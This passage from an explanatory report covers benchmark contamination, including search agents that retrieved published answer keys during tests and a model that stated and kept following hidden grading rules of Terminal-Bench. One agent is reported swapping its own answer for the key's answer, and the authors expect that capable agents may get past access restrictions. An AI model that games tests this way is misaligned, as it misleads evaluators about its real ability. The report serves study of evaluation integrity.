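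In the same paper, the team repeated a test by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned the hidden marking rules of Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. While solving the tasks, the model stated rules it had not been given in 9 of 63 cases, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted the matches, and some may be good guesses. For example, when harmonising a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed the permitted range of each voice, which it could have worked out from a general knowledge of choirs. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that the model continued to follow a hidden rule after they had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

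### Answer keys found during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often three search agents from Perplexity found published answer keys during a test. They gave the agents questions from SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, recorded every page the agents retrieved, and searched those pages for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face.

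| | Questions where an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% |

In some cases, the agents' written reasoning showed that they had used the answer key. One agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, found a different answer in a copy of the benchmark, and gave that instead.

Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the questions for which an agent had found a copy. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than a comparison with the other questions, which may have been harder. On GPQA, that comparison showed no benefit from finding a copy.

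The effect on total benchmark scores was small. On SimpleQA, even a 15-point drop on 1.2% of the questions would lower the total score by less than 0.2 points. Two of the agents answered all of their affected SimpleQA questions correctly, but they also got about 93% of the others right, because ordinary web pages contain the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same calculation gives about half a point, which could matter when leading models have similar scores.

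The true share of affected questions could be higher or lower than these figures. The team's program checked only page addresses, and flagged Hugging Face pages whose address included the benchmark's name. It missed copies on GitHub, in papers and on blogs. For Humanity's Last Exam it searched for the letters "hle", so it could also have flagged unrelated pages with those letters in the address, such as one by a user called Ashley.

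In another experiment, the team limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have copied or discussed the questions, but others could have been ordinary articles. Perplexity's date filter is also unreliable for pages without a recorded date.

The problem also varied by product. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

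Restricting access to a benchmark's official copy doesn't prevent exposure of the questions if other copies are public. The official GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam files on Hugging Face had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies, some without the marker text meant to help developers exclude the file from training. Evaluators can also create copies when they publish their results. Epoch AI displays every SimpleQA Verified question with the models' answers, though it protects those pages against automated visitors.

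Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for browsing, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, which ask for information that is hard to find. These tests face the same risk once someone posts the answers. The risk may be greater, because copying an answer spares the agent a long search that might have failed. Han and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may learn to get past simple access restrictions or encryption.

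### Which leaks come to light

People found the leak in Soofi S because the consortium had published its training data. The consortium had missed the leak despite having both the data and the scores. Qin and colleagues could examine ERNIE because Baidu had released the base model, while the Qwen models attracted suspicion because of their scores. If a company with private data had made the same mistake as the Soofi consortium, and its score had risen by an unremarkable 11 points, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect a leak and no training data to check.

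The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common inflation is, and it makes open developers look worse than secretive ones. The results for the four base models don't provide a rate either, because the models weren't a random sample and leakage varied widely between benchmarks. A useful estimate would require the same check on every leading model, whether or not its score looked odd.
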